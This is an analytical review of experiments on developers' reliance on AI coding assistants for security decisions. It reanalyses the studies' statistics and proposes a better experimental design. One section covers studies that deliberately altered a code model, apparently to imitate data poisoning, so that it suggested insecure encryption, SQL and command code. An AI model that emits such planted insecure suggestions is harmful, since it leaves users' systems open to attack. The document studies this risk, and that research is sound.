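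The highest-scoring student in Yardim and colleagues' laboratory shows how security knowledge could help. This student had no security instruction but already seemed familiar with hashing and salting. After reading a public guide to password storage that recommended Argon2, the student asked Microsoft Copilot for Java code for that function. Someone who has never heard of Argon2 cannot ask for it by name, although a novice could still ask how to store passwords safely.

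Years of programming seem to be a poor predictor of whether developers ask for security. Only six of the 40 freelancers who were given no security instruction protected the passwords at first, though the sample averaged nine years in software development. Among the 40 students in Naiakshina and colleagues' extended experiment, neither Java experience nor security classes had a significant effect on security. But that experiment could have detected only a large effect, and 70% of its students had used Java for two years or less.

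Developers' predictions of what they would do without a security instruction are also unreliable. Of the 40 freelancers who were given one, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without it. The groups were randomly assigned, so if those 31 were right, about three-quarters of the freelancers without the instruction should have stored them securely, but only six of 40 did.

Some developers do not ask because they think the problem is already solved. Six of the 41 freelancers who received the reminder declined to revise their programs. Most of the six had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and several described the result as encrypted. Some freelancers in the 2019 study had also confused encoding with encryption. Two of the six had used ChatGPT, which could probably have corrected the mistake if they had doubted their answer enough to ask.

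A security instruction is an easy way to get developers of any background to ask for security, but its wording may matter a great deal. Yardim and colleagues' instruction named the exact decision, and 30 of the 40 freelancers who received it hashed the passwords in their first version. Mousavi and colleagues said only that they would evaluate security, and two of 44 developers asked Copilot about it on their own initiative. Jost and colleagues also gave a general instruction, and very few of their participants guarded against cross-site request forgery. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, and nobody has tested specific and general instructions side by side with assistants. If specific instructions work better, whoever writes them still has to know which protections to name, and a team of novices may lack that knowledge.

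## Experiments with deliberately insecure suggestions

When a developer using an ordinary assistant submits insecure code, researchers often cannot tell whether the assistant suggested the flaw or the developer ignored better advice. Some researchers have removed this uncertainty by altering an assistant to give insecure advice. Accepting that advice is always an error, so the share of developers who accept it directly measures over-reliance.

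In the formula for the gain from advice, this share is w. If all the advice is wrong, m is 0 and the gain is −w·b, so the assistant can only do harm. It does the most harm to developers who readily accept its advice and would have been right without it.

### Thirty professionals and four decisions

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind with 30 professional developers from three companies. The researchers were concerned about attackers who plant flawed code in the public projects that models learn from. To imitate such an attack, they altered CodeGen 6.1B, a small open model now long out of date, so that it suggested flawed code for the tasks.

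Ten developers used the model for code completion, in which it finishes the line they are typing. Ten used it for code generation, in which it writes a whole piece of code from a description. The other ten had no assistant. The researchers did not tell anyone that the model was faulty.

The three tasks contained four security decisions. In the first task, developers encrypted social security numbers and had to choose a key and an encryption mode. The key should be random, not a fixed value written into the program. For the mode, the assistant suggested ECB, which is weak because it turns identical pieces of text into identical output and so reveals patterns. The second task involved a database query that could be open to SQL injection. In the third, the program ran a system command to look up an internet address, and a careless solution let an attacker add commands.

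| Decision | Took the flaw: completion | Took the flaw: generation | Insecure: completion | Insecure: generation | Insecure: no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Encryption mode | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Database query | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

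Developers took far more of the four flaws with code generation than with code completion, an average of 3.3 against 1.3 when counted per developer (p ≈ 0.001). Oh and colleagues tested this difference by pooling all the decisions, which overstates the evidence because one person's decisions resemble each other. The generation group also made more insecure decisions than the group without an assistant, an average of 3.4 against 1.8 (p ≈ 0.002). The completion group averaged 2.4, which is not clearly different from the 1.8 of the group without an assistant.

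A flawed suggestion did less harm when developers were likely to make the mistake anyway. Nine of the ten developers with code generation accepted the flawed database query, but nine of the ten without an assistant made the same kind of mistake. Only seven accepted the flawed system command, but it did far more damage because eight of the ten unassisted developers got that decision right. The formula fits these results well. With w from the generation group and b from the unassisted group, it predicts 0.6, 1.8, 0.1 and 2.4 secure solutions out of ten for the four decisions, and the actual numbers were 0, 2, 1 and 3.

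The unassisted developers did better mainly because of secure defaults and good example code rather than their own judgement. All eight who wrote a safe system command had left a setting at its secure default without considering it. Four developers found the same web page on encryption, which had sound example code. The faulty assistant's suggestions mostly took the place of these defaults and examples.

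### Trusted less, accepted more

Before the experiment, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people about ordinary coding tools. About 90% were students, although 83% had been paid to program. In the survey, 51% said they trusted code completion often or always, compared with 12% for code generation. In the experiment, a different set of people accepted far more flaws from code generation than from code completion, which again suggests that stated trust is a poor guide to reliance.

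Screen recordings suggest that developers with code completion accepted the insecure suggestions less often partly because they seldom saw them. They usually started by looking for an example on the web, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted in a complete piece of code. Developers with code generation mostly got their first version from the assistant, checked whether it worked and submitted it.

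One developer using code completion had already chosen a secure encryption mode when the program produced an unrelated error. While fixing the error, the developer accepted the assistant's suggestion of ECB, an insecure mode, without questioning it. Developers can therefore undo a secure choice while fixing an unrelated problem.

Developers' decisions to accept or reject insecure code did not always reflect their security judgement. One developer rejected the assistant's code in two tasks because they doubted it would work, and would have used it if they had known the tool was reliable. Another recognised the problem with a fixed key and tried to generate a random one, but ran into errors, ran short of time and used the assistant's fixed key. This developer over-relied on the assistant by the usual definition, but because of time pressure, not ignorance.

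The survey also gives a reason to doubt self-reported security experience. Although 82% of respondents said they had some, only 8% found both flaws in a short quiz. Those who reported security experience trusted the tools' code more than the others did, and Oh and colleagues suggest this was because they felt able to spot and fix any problems.

### The split at four years

Oh and colleagues also divided the 30 developers at four years of experience and concluded that the less experienced ones appeared to write more secure code. Several of the percentages behind this conclusion are wrong. Of the 13 less experienced developers, four used a secure key and four used an insecure mode. They report each four as "69.23%", but four of 13 is 31%. The counts match the paper's table of individual results, so they are probably right.

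For the system command, the paper describes seven of 16 experienced developers as 41%, which is the percentage for seven of 17. It also counts 13 insecure solutions, while its table shows 14, so one developer is missing from one of the groups. The corrected figures are:

| Secure decisions | Under four years | Four years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 4 of 13 (31%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Encryption mode | 9 of 13 (69%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
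| Database query | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| System command | 6 or 7 of 13 (46% or 54%) | 10 or 9 of 17 (59% or 53%) |

The less experienced developers did somewhat better on encryption and about the same on the rest. The largest gap was 19 percentage points, for the encryption mode. If experience made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 45% of the time. A comparison of groups this size would reliably detect only a difference of around 50 points or more. Oh and colleagues also found no significant correlation between experience and acceptance of the flaws.

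The comparison is also a poor measure of how people respond to bad advice, because it includes the ten developers who had no assistant and so never saw a bad suggestion. Five of the seven secure keys came from these developers. The other two came from developers with an assistant, one from each experience group.

Oh and colleagues also report that five less experienced developers and two experienced ones avoided both of the assistant's encryption flaws. Six of these seven had code completion, and at least four of the six pasted code from the web, so they may never have seen the assistant's flawed suggestions. Five of the seven still wrote an insecure key.

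It is unclear what the four years measure. The 30 developers had an average of ten years' programming experience, with a standard deviation of 5.2, but if 13 of them had programmed for less than four years, the standard deviation would have to be at least 6. The split may be by years in a job instead. In any case, the experiment gives no good reason to think that experience makes developers more or less likely to accept bad advice.

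### Twelve security specialists

Twelve of the 30 developers worked in cybersecurity, four in each group. The individual results can be used to compare how many flaws they and the other 18 accepted.

| Flaws taken from the assistant | Security specialists | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Code generation | 11 of 16 (69%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

The specialists accepted more flaws than the other participants with one tool and fewer with the other, but there were only four specialists per tool, so these differences may well be due to chance. One specialist protected the system command by blocking two special characters. Oh and colleagues counted this as secure, but an attacker could still add a command using other characters.

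The specialists averaged 1.75 secure decisions out of four without an assistant and 1.0 with code generation, while the other developers averaged 2.6 and 0.3. The faulty assistant therefore lowered the other developers' average by about 1.5 more decisions than the specialists'. This is a rough estimate of the interaction effect, and its standard error is almost 1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Part of the difference also comes from the specialists' surprisingly weak results without an assistant.

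Most specialists recognised the security issues when interviewers raised them afterwards, but many knew little about sound encryption practice and said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the limited time. One said, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding." Most of the other developers built program analysis tools, which is somewhat related to security, so they were not ordinary novices either.

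### Warning developers about MD5

If developers accept bad advice because they do not think about security, a warning might help. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina, 2025) tested this with 76 freelancers, who worked online on a password storage task. In three of the four conditions, developers had an altered assistant resembling ChatGPT, which suggested storing the passwords with MD5. The three interventions were prompts about security, warnings that the assistant's suggestion was insecure, and published password storage guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and NIST, the American standards agency.

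All three interventions made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those notified about the insecure recommendation still accepted a weak suggestion. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many were confident in their choice. This is a more worrying form of over-reliance than forgetting about security, because these developers had a reason to reconsider and still reached the wrong conclusion. Reminding developers to think about password storage does not help much if they believe that MD5 is good enough.

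The 32% figure is imprecise. If the researchers divided the freelancers evenly, each condition had 19 people, and 32% could mean six of 19. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 15% to 54%. A study of this size would also provide little evidence about whether warnings work better for novices. A comparison of two such conditions would include 38 people, and it could reliably detect a difference between novices' and experienced developers' responses to warnings only if that difference were at least about 90 percentage points.

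Awareness of security is also a weaker outcome than secure code. In Yardim and colleagues' experiment with ordinary assistants, an explicit instruction to store passwords securely did improve the code. Those assistants could give good advice when asked, but a developer with an altered assistant has to find the right answer elsewhere.

### Rare mistakes and good advice

Experiments with planted flaws measure how often people accept wrong advice, but not how often they will receive it. MD5 is an extreme example of a flaw that is rare unless planted. Of the 46 freelancers in Yardim and colleagues' experiment who reported using an ordinary assistant, only two submitted code that hashed passwords with MD5.

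The effect of insecure suggestions depends on how often they occur. In Veracode's most recent test, about 16% of database commands were open to SQL injection. If developers accepted 90% of these, as they did with code generation in Oh and colleagues' experiment, about 15% of their database commands would contain the flaw, compared with 90% if every suggested command were vulnerable. This estimate assumes that developers are equally watchful when mistakes are rare. They may check less after a long run of good advice, or they may be more likely to notice a flaw that stands out from otherwise sound code.

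A larger problem for judging warnings is that these experiments do not measure under-reliance. If every suggestion that matters is wrong, a developer who rejects everything gets a perfect result. Suppose, as a constructed example, that a warning appears beside all of an assistant's advice and cuts acceptance from 100% to 32%, whether the advice is right or wrong. Let b again be 0.2 for a novice and 0.7 for an expert. The chances of a secure decision are then:

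| Constructed example | All advice wrong | 90% of advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, no warning | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Novice, warned | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Expert, no warning | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Expert, warned | 0.48 | 0.76 |

The warning helps both developers when all the advice is wrong. When most of the advice is right, it harms both, and it harms the novice much more than the experienced developer. A warning that appeared only beside insecure advice would avoid this problem, but a company would need a reliable way to detect such advice. In an experiment, the researchers already know which advice is insecure. To find out whether a warning improves judgement, they would have to mix good and bad advice and measure how often developers accept each.

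Participants may also trust an assistant more because researchers provided it. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, developers had to work with the tool they were assigned, and they could reasonably have assumed that somebody had checked it. But some security specialists suspected that the experiment was about security, which may have made them more careful. The imaginary application also gave everyone less reason to care about the result than a real one would. Because these influences work in different directions, the acceptance rates could be too high or too low.

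### Good advice followed by bad

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the mixed design. In this study, 15 people were asked to set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot built on Llama 3.2. The participants were ordinary computer users, so the results may not carry over to developers. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two, and the order of the tasks varied. A record of participants' actions on the laptop showed whether they followed the advice.

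Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. They were most suspicious when the chatbot told them to leave the laptop unencrypted or to disable its automatic screen lock, because this contradicted what they already knew. They generally accepted advice to run several antivirus programs at once. The chatbot's justification, that one program might catch what another missed, matched what they already believed. This fits the idea that people are worst at catching errors they would make themselves, and suggests that a plausible explanation can make bad advice more persuasive.

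The setting encouraged participants to follow the chatbot. Lit and colleagues told them that the study was evaluating its usefulness and instructed them in the written tasks to ask it for advice. Participants also could not search the web. A developer at work can check the assistant's answer against the official documentation, though the recordings from Oh and colleagues' experiment suggest that many developers using a code generation tool would not.

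Newer assistants give developers different kinds of changes to accept or reject. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) examines tools that propose the next edit without waiting for a request. It includes a survey on how closely developers check such edits, but a survey cannot measure how many flawed edits they would accept. No experiment appears to have planted flaws in a coding agent's work, and the 2026 experiments by Jost and colleagues, Yardim and colleagues, and Mousavi and colleagues all used unaltered assistants. With an agent, the developer often has to find the flaw in a finished change that already works, which is closer to reviewing a colleague's code than to accepting or rejecting a line.

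## Choosing and ranking security requirements

In the experiments so far, developers made security decisions while writing code for an assigned task. Many security decisions come earlier, when a team lists the protections a system should have and chooses which to build first. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later, because a reviewer who checks the code against the list will not notice a protection missing from the list.

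### Must, should, could and won't

A security requirement describes a protection that a system should provide, such as storing passwords only as salted hashes. Developers seldom have time to build every protection, so they have to rank the requirements. One common method is MoSCoW, whose capital letters stand for "must have", "should have", "could have" and "won't have this time".

The Agile Business Consortium, a non-profit organisation that publishes rules for the method, defines a must-have as something without which the product would be pointless, illegal or unsafe. A should-have is important, but the product is still viable without it, perhaps with an awkward workaround. Leaving out a could-have does less damage. Items in the last category stay on the list so everyone knows the team has postponed them. The consortium suggests identifying must-haves by asking whether the team would stop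 the release if it learned the night before that the item was missing. Must-haves should take up at most 60% of the work, because a team that calls everything essential has nothing to drop when time runs short.

For the registration form, a ranking might look like this:

| Priority | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Must have | Store passwords as salted Argon2 hashes | A thief who copied the database could otherwise read every password |
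| Should have | Limit repeated login attempts | The owner could watch the login records by hand for a few weeks |
| Could have | Show a password strength meter | The form can simply reject short passwords |
| Won't have this time | Support physical security keys | Few visitors own one |

A developer could rank these four badly, for example by putting the strength meter above the login limit. A developer could also forget a protection, as this table does with cross-site request forgery, and the ranking wouldn't reveal the omission. An assistant might help developers list protections without improving how they rank them, so studies need to measure the two separately.

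### Twenty-three students and 48 ratings

In May 2025, Fujs, Vavpotič and colleagues studied this kind of decision with 23 postgraduate students in Ljubljana who were developing a web application for a course (*Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements*, 2025). Twelve could use any assistant they liked, and six of them chose ChatGPT. The other 11 had to work without an assistant.

Each student listed 15 security requirements for the application, then chose two must-haves, two should-haves and two could-haves. They put the remaining nine in a fourth and last category. Students rated each of the six chosen requirements from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including cost, effect on user experience and the risk of omitting the requirement. Each student therefore gave 48 ratings.

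Access to an assistant made no significant difference to any of the ratings. The researchers also compared students with no professional experience, one year, and two or more years. Five of the 48 ratings differed significantly between these groups:

| Median rating | No experience (10 students) | One year (6) | Two or more years (7) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, first should-have | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.010 |
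| Cost, second could-have | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.018 |
| Effect on user experience, first should-have | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.036 |
| Risk if left out, second should-have | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Risk if left out, first could-have | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.003 |

Fujs and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small, but conclude that professional experience "played a notable role" in the ratings and that access to an assistant did not.

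### What 48 tests produce by chance

If experience makes no difference, 48 tests at the usual 5% threshold yield 2.4 false positives on average. Five or more would occur about 9% of the time if the tests were independent, but they are not, because the same 23 people supplied all the ratings. This dependence does not change the average, but it makes clusters of false positives more common, so the true figure is probably higher.

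The Bonferroni correction deals with this problem by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here, that lowers the threshold to about 0.001. The smallest p-value is 0.003, so none of the five results remains significant. The same is true under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is less strict because it tolerates a few false positives among the accepted results. If the researchers also compared the students with and without an assistant on all 48 ratings, as the paper implies, they ran 96 tests. Chance alone would produce 4.8 significant results on average, and they found five.

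The medians do not form a convincing pattern either. If experience made students expect higher costs, the difference should appear for most of the six priorities, but it was significant for only two. In the result with the smallest p-value, students with no experience and those with two or more years had the same median, and only those with one year differed.

Fujs and colleagues noticed that none of the differences concerned must-haves, and suggested that everyone recognises the most basic protections. This may be true, but five false positives scattered at random over the 48 ratings would all fall outside the must-haves about 12% of the time. Averaging each student's six ratings for a criterion would have been better, because it would have reduced the noise and cut the number of tests from 48 to eight.

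### Ratings without a right answer

The lack of a difference between students with and without an assistant is also weak evidence. With groups of 12 and 11, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is more than a full point on the five-point scale if the ratings had a standard deviation of one point. The researchers also assigned students to groups by where they sat, which may have put friends together, and let the assisted students decide how much to use the assistant.

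The main problem is that nobody scored the quality of the choices, and a larger sample would not have solved this. Each student rated their own priorities, so one student's first should-have could be a login limit and another's two-factor authentication. A higher cost rating may only mean that the student chose a more expensive protection. Fujs and colleagues say that students without experience "significantly underestimated" costs, but nobody measured what the features would cost, so the more experienced students may instead have overestimated them.

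The researchers ask whether assistants could narrow the gap between novices and experienced developers but do not claim to answer this. They tested the effects of assistance and experience separately and did not test for an interaction. With 23 people, even if they were divided equally into four groups, such a test would reliably detect only a difference of well over two standard deviations. The most experienced group were students with two or more years of internships, freelance jobs and similar work, who would count as novices in many other studies.

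The experiment shows that students with access to an assistant did not judge their own priorities very differently from how the other students judged theirs. Their priorities could still have been much better or much worse than those of the other students.

### Help with making the list

Two experiments on privacy, a related field, suggest that assistants can help people identify risks. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people who worked on AI products to describe three privacy risks in a proposed product and plan how to reduce them. They randomly gave half the participants a tool based on GPT-4.1 and the other half a structured document to fill in. Thirteen privacy experts then scored the reports without knowing which tool each participant had used.

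On a six-point scale, the experts rated the relevance of the risks at an average of 5.1 with the assistant and 4.1 without it. They rated how well the plans addressed the risks at an average of 4.4 with the assistant and 3.4 without it. Both differences were significant, although the analysis of the plans overstates the evidence because it treated several experts' scores for one plan as independent. Participants rated the usability of the two tools almost equally, with averages of 76.0 and 75.6 out of 100. Similar self-reports, like those in the Ljubljana experiment, are therefore weak evidence that the work was equally good.

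The assistant may not fully explain the better reports. The group that used it worked in an interactive web application, while the other group worked in an ordinary online document, and the assistant's fluent writing may have impressed the experts. Some participants also accepted its suggestions unchanged, so better reports do not necessarily reflect better judgement. None of the participants were privacy experts, so the results cannot be compared by expertise.

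Li, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAkinator*, first watched 12 novices use NIST privacy worksheets and found that they often missed important design decisions unless prompted. The researchers then built an assistant that asks developers multiple-choice questions, for instance about how long to keep data. In an experiment with 24 people, those using the assistant identified 47% more key decisions than those using the worksheets, in 73% less time. Not knowing what to ask was a serious obstacle for developers who used ordinary assistants to write code. With a tool like this, developers don't need to know what to ask, but they still have to judge how likely and how harmful each risk is.

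Models can also produce long lists without a developer's help. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026), five models generated 84 requirements for a security training system, and the researchers reduced these to 27 distinct ones. Five experts judged them necessary in 133 of 135 ratings. This is encouraging for completeness, but it doesn't help a team with time for only six protections decide which to choose.

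Results have been less favourable for threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong with a system's design. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with those of human novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts found. Assistants may therefore add more to a novice's list of threats than to an expert's, but the study did not test people using the tools.

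### Sorting good suggestions from bad

A longer list is useful only if the developer can reject the bad entries. In *The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers* (2026), 127 undergraduates designed domain models, which outline the things a program must represent and how they are related. Those who started from a model-generated draft kept an average of 85% of its correct elements and 67% of its incorrect ones. If we treat these figures as the acceptance rates g and w in the formula for the gain from advice, the students were not very selective, accepting good suggestions only about 1.3 times as often as bad ones. This comparison is rough because the students might have included some of the same elements without the draft.

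*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports a pilot experiment that is closer to security decisions. Forty-one master's students were shown ten real threats and ten bogus ones and judged which were realistic. Each student had ChatGPT-3.5, a diagram of how data moved through the system, both, or neither. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

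| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| ChatGPT and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with ChatGPT accepted more real threats and more bogus ones than students without it. On average, they made no more correct judgements, so the assistant seems to have made them more willing to accept threats rather than better at telling real ones from bogus ones. All the students with ChatGPT took its first answer. The exact numbers mean little because each group had about ten students and the model is now very old. The pattern still matters for ranking, because a bogus threat can take the place of a real one when a team has room for only two must-haves.

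Newer models did not clearly help with a related task. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 students look for badly worded requirements in specifications for two video games, once with ChatGPT (GPT-4o or GPT-4.1) and once without. Their detection scores were about 8% lower with ChatGPT, though the uncertainty intervals overlapped. ChatGPT made almost no difference to how well they judged whether the problems they found were harmful. Judging harm is more like ranking than finding problems is, but the specifications were not about security.

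This research mostly uses experienced people as judges. In *Auspex* (2025), security experts mostly agreed that an assistant improved the experience of threat modelling, but the researchers did not measure whether it helped the experts produce better threat models.

### An experiment with expert-scored priorities

To test whether assistants help developers prioritize security requirements, and which developers benefit, researchers would need to give all participants the same systems and the same candidate protections. Participants could first list the protections they think each system needs, which would show what they overlook, and then sort a fixed list of 15 protections into the four MoSCoW categories. Their sorting would be scored against that of a panel of security specialists, who would sort the same protections independently beforehand. If the specialists disagreed widely, there would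 be no right answer to use for scoring.

A simple score would count how many categories separate the participant's placement of each protection from the panel's. Putting password hashing under "could have" when the panel calls it a must-have would add two points. Fluent writing could not affect this score. Experts could judge the participants' own lists by the criteria in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*. In that paper, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues argue that a useful threat description suggests a remedy, explains why the threat matters and fits the particular system.

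*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses applications with deliberate, known flaws, which are another possible benchmark. This avoids relying on expert opinion, but a list of flaws does not show which to fix first, and the best-known applications may be in a model's training data.

The participants should include developers with clearly different amounts of experience, such as under two years and over ten, and their security experience should be recorded separately. They could be assigned to conditions as in *Beyond Automation* (2026), which paired 40 penetration testers (people who attack systems to find weaknesses) mainly by experience and then randomly assigned the members of each pair to different conditions.

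Everyone in the assisted group should see the assistant's ranking, which would be sound for some systems and contain known mistakes for others. The researchers could then measure over-reliance and under-reliance in the same people. Having participants rank the requirements for a final system without assistance would show whether any improvement lasted. Before collecting data, the researchers should name one main score and one test of whether the gain differs by experience.

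Such a study would need about 500 people to reliably detect a difference in gain of half a standard deviation if each person ranked one system. If each person ranked four systems, and the correlation between one person's scores were 0.3, about 240 people would be enough. Detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, again with four systems each, would take about 95 people. That is fewer than the 159 developers Jost and colleagues recruited, but half of the 95 would need to be highly experienced.

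## Reading unfamiliar code and judging threats

Few experiments on developers have included enough experienced people to compare them with novices. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 novices and 24 experts who analyse programs that others have written. Each participant solved one problem with an assistant and another without it. With the assistant, the novices gained understanding about twice as fast, while the experts' rate did not change significantly. The evidence that assistants help novices more is stronger here than in any study of software development, but it is weaker than it first appears.

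### Working out what a program does

Developers usually compile a program before it runs, which turns readable source code into machine instructions. Most function names, variable names and comments are lost in the process. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form. Analysts use it to study malicious software and to look for vulnerabilities when they do not have the source code, according to EURECOM, a French research institute involved in the experiment.

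Participants described themselves as novices or experts. The novices had an average of two years' experience of reverse engineering, and the experts had six. They worked in a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code, and could not run the programs. The assistant could summarise a function, suggest names, identify a standard algorithm, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions in a chat. GPT-4o was the default model, but participants could choose others, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sessions took place in 2024 and 2025, so these models are now old.

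One of the two problems involved a program that stored encrypted files for several users. Participants had to explain how an attacker could read one of the administrator's files. The program let any user display files from other users' folders, including a hash of the administrator's encryption key. The key depended on only two bytes, so an attacker could try each of the 65,536 possibilities until one matched the hash.

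Basque and colleagues scored each written explanation from 0 to 8, with a point for each of seven facts about the program and one for a fully correct solution. Two researchers scored the explanations independently and agreed on 98% of the points. The understanding rate was the score divided by the time spent, in points per minute.

### The novices' gain

The novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the assistant and 0.07 with it, an increase of 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). Elsewhere, the paper gives their unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the increase much smaller. That figure is probably an average over both conditions, because it is about halfway between 0.04 and 0.07, and the scores reported beside it, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, match the averages for all sessions in the paper's summary table.

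A higher rate can mean that people understood more, finished sooner, or both. Participants decided when to stop, and an incomplete explanation still counted. Someone who scored 2 and stopped after 15 minutes would have a higher rate than someone who solved the whole problem in 80 minutes. Basque and colleagues do not give the novices' scores and times separately for the two conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better understanding.

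The scoring also favoured the assistant's main strength, which was naming standard algorithms. Such names made up five of the 14 facts that earned points across both problems. The assistant named these functions accurately 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. A novice could therefore earn points by copying the assistant's label, which is useful in practice but does not show better judgement.

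### A comparison the paper does not make

Basque and colleagues conclude that the assistant narrows the gap between novices and experts. They tested each group's gain separately and found that only one was significant. They did not test whether the two gains differed (the interaction effect).

The experts' gain, which the paper calls marginal, may not have been zero. The paper does not give their average for each condition, but it can be estimated from other averages. All assisted participants averaged 0.08, and experts averaged 0.08 over both conditions. Combined with the novices' figures, this suggests that the experts' rate rose from very roughly 0.07 to 0.09. Rounding makes the estimate imprecise, but it is compatible with a gain about half as large as the novices'.

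An experiment of this size could reliably detect a difference between the gains only if that difference was around one standard deviation or larger. The data are not public, so nobody else can run the test.

The claim that assisted novices reached the experts' level has a similar weakness. It is based on finding no significant difference between the groups. With 24 people in each group, even a difference of 0.8 standard deviations would go undetected a fifth of the time.

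The ranking of individual participants gives a reason to doubt that assisted novices and experts performed alike. The ten people with the highest rates on the assisted problem were evenly split between novices and experts, but nine of the ten with the lowest rates were novices. If the two groups performed alike, such a lopsided bottom ten would arise only about 1% of the time.

The top ten averaged 0.17 points per minute and the bottom ten 0.02. If the five novices in the top ten scored near its average, they contributed nearly half of the novices' total, while more than a third of the novices learned very little. The average novice did about as well as an expert, but a manager who gave one novice an assistant could not count on that result. The paper does not rank the unassisted sessions in the same way, so it does not show whether the assistant widened the spread or the novices already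 varied this much.

### How the best participants used the assistant

The best and worst performers asked the assistant a similar number of questions overall, but the best asked fewer about each function they queried (an average of 1.7, compared with 3.4 for the worst). Nine of the top ten asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it. Basque and colleagues take this to suggest that assistants are most useful for a first impression. Another possible explanation is that people who understood a function had no reason to return to it, while those who were confused came back and asked again.

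Participants who named more functions and variables themselves understood the programs better, but the number of names the assistant inserted was not linked to understanding. The most common successful sequence was to ask for a summary and then choose a name by hand. The researchers suggest that naming something forces the analyst to commit to an idea about what it does. Here too, the cause could run the other way, since understanding a function makes it easier to name.

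People who often used assistants for reverse engineering asked about 20 questions per problem, compared with 35 for the others, but did not understand the programs significantly better or faster.

### Vulnerabilities that did not exist

Three assisted participants described a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets a program write past the end of its reserved memory) in a program that had none. The assistant had suggested the flaw to each of them, in a different function each time. They spent more than three times as long as average on those functions.

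Participants who used the vulnerability-finding feature more often tended to have lower understanding scores. People who were already stuck may have been more likely to try it, so the correlation does not show that the feature caused the low scores. Participants used it only 34 times in total. One novice concluded that they were "better off searching for the vulnerability myself".

The researchers' summary for EURECOM overstates the problem by reporting that in about 20% of sessions, participants pursued false ideas that the assistant had introduced. In the paper, 20 of the 96 written explanations contained an error, but ten of those came from people working without an assistant. Only the three invented buffer overflows are clearly traced to the model's suggestions. Following wrong advice was harmful, but the assistant did not increase the number of explanations with errors.

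Experts' total time hardly changed with the assistant, but they divided it differently. They were about two and a half times as fast on four functions that implemented standard algorithms, and much slower on two functions written specifically for the problem. The researchers compared dozens of functions, so a few differences could be due to chance. But only 13 of the 50 functions were standard, and the four on which experts were faster were all among them, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

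The slower work on custom functions may not be a sign of harm. Experts who saved time on familiar code could have chosen to spend it on the unfamiliar parts. Of the 48 participants, 44 agreed that the assistant had helped them understand functions faster. They included most of the experts, even though the experts' overall rate had not clearly improved.

### Suspicious emails and network traffic

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied two kinds of security judgement that require no code. In one task, 34 people decided whether emails were phishing (fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or other information). In the other, 24 people with a background in computer science decided whether records of network traffic showed an attack. The assistant used Llama 2 7B, a small and now very old model, for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic.

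Everyone judged some items alone and others with the assistant. The table also shows how the models did by themselves.

| | Person alone | Person with assistant | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails flagged that were phishing | 73% | 77% | 60% |
| Phishing emails caught | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Traffic samples flagged that were attacks | 73% | 78% | 100% |
| Attacks caught | 59% | 75% | 50% |

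Tariq and colleagues describe the improvements as significant but report no significance test for them. The largest gain was in the share of attacks caught, apparently 18 of 24 with the assistant and 24 of 41 without it. A difference that large would arise by chance almost a fifth of the time. Everyone in the traffic task also worked without the assistant first, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

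Participants using the assistant did better overall than the model alone on both tasks, which suggests that they were not merely copying its answers. But the figures for the models come from only six emails and four traffic samples, and a model may answer differently when a person questions it.

Participants gave an initial answer, consulted the assistant and could then revise it. The record of these revisions is the more useful part of the experiment.

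| What happened | Emails | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 14 | 14 |
| Abandoned a right answer after wrong advice (over-reliance) | 3 | 5 |
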